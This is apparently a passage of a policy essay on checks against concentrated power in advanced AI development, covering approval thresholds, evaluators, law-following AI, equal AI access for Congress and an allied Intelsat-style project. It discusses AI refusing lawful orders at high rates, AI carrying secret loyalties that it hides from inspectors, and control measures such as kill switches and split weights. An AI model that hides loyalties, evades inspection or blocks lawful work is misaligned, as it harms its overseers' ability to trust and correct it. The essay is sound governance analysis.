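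Another limit would be to require a central body's approval for any training run much larger than the last. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests at every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, those increases come about every three, six and eight months, respectively. If AI sped up progress tenfold, a doubling would take about nine days, and a body that needed a month to decide would either delay development constantly or approve runs without properly reviewing them.

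Amodei's proposed law would require companies to have outside evaluators on site, who could see how a company used models it hadn't released. The evaluators couldn't stop the company unless a regulator acted on their reports, but if the company expelled them, everyone would know something was wrong. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning and failed to prevent the test, and they might have only weeks to respond to a company whose AI was improving rapidly.

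### AI that declines unlawful orders

Under either arrangement, inspectors would have to check AI for secret loyalties. Anthropic's 2025 experiment suggests they would need access to the AI's weights and training data. They should check the AI before it helps build its successor, and they should use tools from a different developer, since AI from the same developer might share the loyalty and hide it.

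Checks of this kind would not catch an AI that openly obeys its commander. Forethought's policy paper discusses "law-following AI", which developers would train to obey the law rather than just its instructions. This might replace some of the protection lost when AI takes over from soldiers and officials who could refuse unlawful orders, but someone would still have to decide which orders are unlawful.

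| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | Can decide at once | May misread the law, and its developer trained it how to read it |
| The president's lawyers | Know the secret facts | Work for the person who gave the order |
| A court | Doesn't answer to the president | Usually too slow |
| A panel from several institutions | Has no single master | May deadlock in an emergency |

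In 2002 Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that waterboarding prisoners was legal, so an AI that deferred to the president's lawyers would have helped the CIA do it. Courts are more independent, but they may rule too late. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and several commanders refused his orders within hours. The country's constitution allows martial law in some circumstances, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that he had acted illegally. An AI in the commanders' position would have had to decide that night, without a ruling, whether to obey.

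Mistakes would also be common. Suppose a government's AI receives a million orders a day, of which ten are unlawful. It refuses nine of those ten, but it also refuses one in a thousand of the lawful orders. That makes about 1,000 mistaken refusals and nine correct ones, so fewer than 1% of its refusals are correct. Officials would soon demand a way to override it, which would be reasonable given how many lawful orders it blocked.

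A narrower rule would cause fewer mistakes. Developers could train the AI to refuse only flagrant attacks on the constitutional order, such as arresting legislators to stop a vote, and to carry out doubtful orders but report them to a court or a congressional committee. Officials could still use the AI to break many laws, but not in secret. Forethought also wants agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data on how the government uses their models, so without such logs nobody outside the executive can see how it uses them.

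None of this helps if a president can have the AI retrained. *AGI and World Government*, also by Forethought, expects that a project's governing board would by default have final authority over the principles its AI follows and could change them. Whoever controls the board could therefore change what the AI refuses to do. Officials could also replace the AI with an open model that has no such principles, so Congress would have to regulate which models agencies may use as well as how those models behave. If several institutions had to approve every change, the chips could enforce the rule by running only versions that all of them had digitally signed. This would work only as long as the executive could not replace the chips.

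### Equal AI for Congress and the courts

Overseers are more likely to notice an abuse if their AI is as good as the executive's. Forethought reports that a recent executive order gives some parts of the government frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted users. A month makes little difference at today's pace, but if capability doubled monthly, the executive's AI would be twice as capable as that of the legislators investigating it. Congress could close this gap by requiring that all three branches get each model on the same day.

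Legislators and judges would also have to learn to use AI. Forethought suggests training, custom software, placements for technical experts and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, the science advisory office that Congress closed in 1995. None of this is very expensive, and Congress can start without the executive's help because it controls its own budget.

Private development makes this easier, because Congress can buy a model from a company the Pentagon doesn't use and run it on its own servers.

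### A project shared among allies

A group of allied countries could own the project together, as an alternative to an American state project or private development. The governments would be in charge, although companies would probably do the work under contract. Under Bostrom's open global investment, by contrast, foreigners would buy shares in private companies.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization as its precedent. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded the organisation in 1964, two years after the American law that began the process. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but chose to share one to win over developing countries during the Cold War. By 1969 the organisation's satellites covered the world, in time to broadcast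 the moon landing.

The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which the United States could get only with some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, some of those decisions needed only 8.5% more, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. Europe could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40%.

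Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| | Intelsat in 1964 | The proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, and never less than 50.5% | 52% |
| Major decisions | The United States plus 12.5% of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
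| Physical safeguards | Members could own their ground stations | Shared kill switches, and encrypted weights split among the founders |
| Permanent terms | Agreed later, in force from 1973 | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |

The requirement for two-thirds of the votes may be weaker than it looks. Companies could buy up to 23% of the project's shares, but without votes. If they bought the full 23% and members counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, enough to meet the requirement alone. Preventing the United States from making major decisions by itself would then depend on the rule that six of the nine founders must agree.

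Shared ownership would stop the United States from dominating its allies, but the alliance might still dominate everyone else. Members would ban other large training runs in their territory. Non-members that did the same would receive a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could join, though not as a founder. If it declined, it would face a richer rival that controlled most of the chip supply chain, and might find that at least as threatening as an American project.

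Within the United States, the allies would be a check on the president, who could not dismiss them. The founders would have to approve the AI's basic principles, which should prevent it from being loyal to one person or country. *AGI and World Government* by Forethought argues that if one member's government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They would have a strong reason to do so if an American dictator threatened them, but they might care much less about a president who used approved models to spy on Americans, as long as he left their own citizens alone.

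The Intelsat study leaves open whether members could enforce their agreement against one that gained a decisive advantage. The split weights and kill switches are meant to enforce it by making it hard for the United States to seize the model. Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles in a similar way from 1959 to 1963. Each missile needed a British crew to launch it and an American officer with the key to arm its warhead. But a model's weights have to be decrypted for it to run, and half the project's computers would be in the United States. American troops who seized a data centre before anyone used the kill switch might capture a working copy.

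The Intelsat precedent is weaker in other ways too. Armed forces used separate satellites for their most secret work, whereas the same AI could serve both businesses and generals. The United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it accepted fewer votes later in return for control at the start. If its lead in AI were growing, it would have less reason to make that bargain. Allies have more leverage now, though, because American developers depend on Dutch machines for making chips. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* thought it would be hard or impossible to keep the technology from spreading beyond a multinational project. Each new member would add people and buildings to guard.

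Forethought's 2026 proposal tentatively favors an allied project over an American one or regulated companies. It cites bureaucracy as a risk, along with the concentration of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson, but predicts that the allied veto would reduce the danger.

### Rules that a government can revoke

The main objection to all these plans for a single project is that a government can undo them. Hadshar and Davidson note that limits on a monopoly are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A president can replace a board, and Congress can repeal a ban on lobbying during a crisis. Competition between companies doesn't depend on anyone's permission in this way. OpenAI can't abolish Anthropic, and it loses customers if it treats them badly, regardless of who is president.

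But competition also depends on what the state allows. In 1960 AT&T told regulators that it planned its own international satellite system, and it was ahead in much of the technology. Two years later Congress passed a law giving the job to a new company, COMSAT, and the first Intelsat treaty then ruled out separate regional systems. The government blocked AT&T's plan partly because it feared a monopoly. It could also block private competition to build superintelligence by licensing only one developer or by giving one company all the electricity and chips it could use.

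Private development also depends on rules that Congress can repeal as easily as it can repeal limits on a state project. If one company's AI began to improve itself quickly, customers and rivals might soon be unable to restrain the company, and only rules such as requiring it to sell its model weights would keep its rivals in the race.

However, some restraints are easier to undo than others. A president might escape the limits on a state project just by dismissing a few officials and classifying the reasons. He would have to buy out, seize or ruin several companies to end competition, and the public would notice. Courts stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills and most of the ban on Anthropic, but only because the government obeyed the judges.

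A project's designers can narrow the gap with sunset clauses, which Forethought suggests in a policy paper. Under these clauses, the project's legal authority, rather than the limits on it, expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. A president who wanted to keep the project but drop its safeguards would then need a majority in Congress. An expired law would not stop a project that already controlled its own guards and electricity, so Congress would have to set the date before the project gained that control, with no reliable way of knowing when that would happen.
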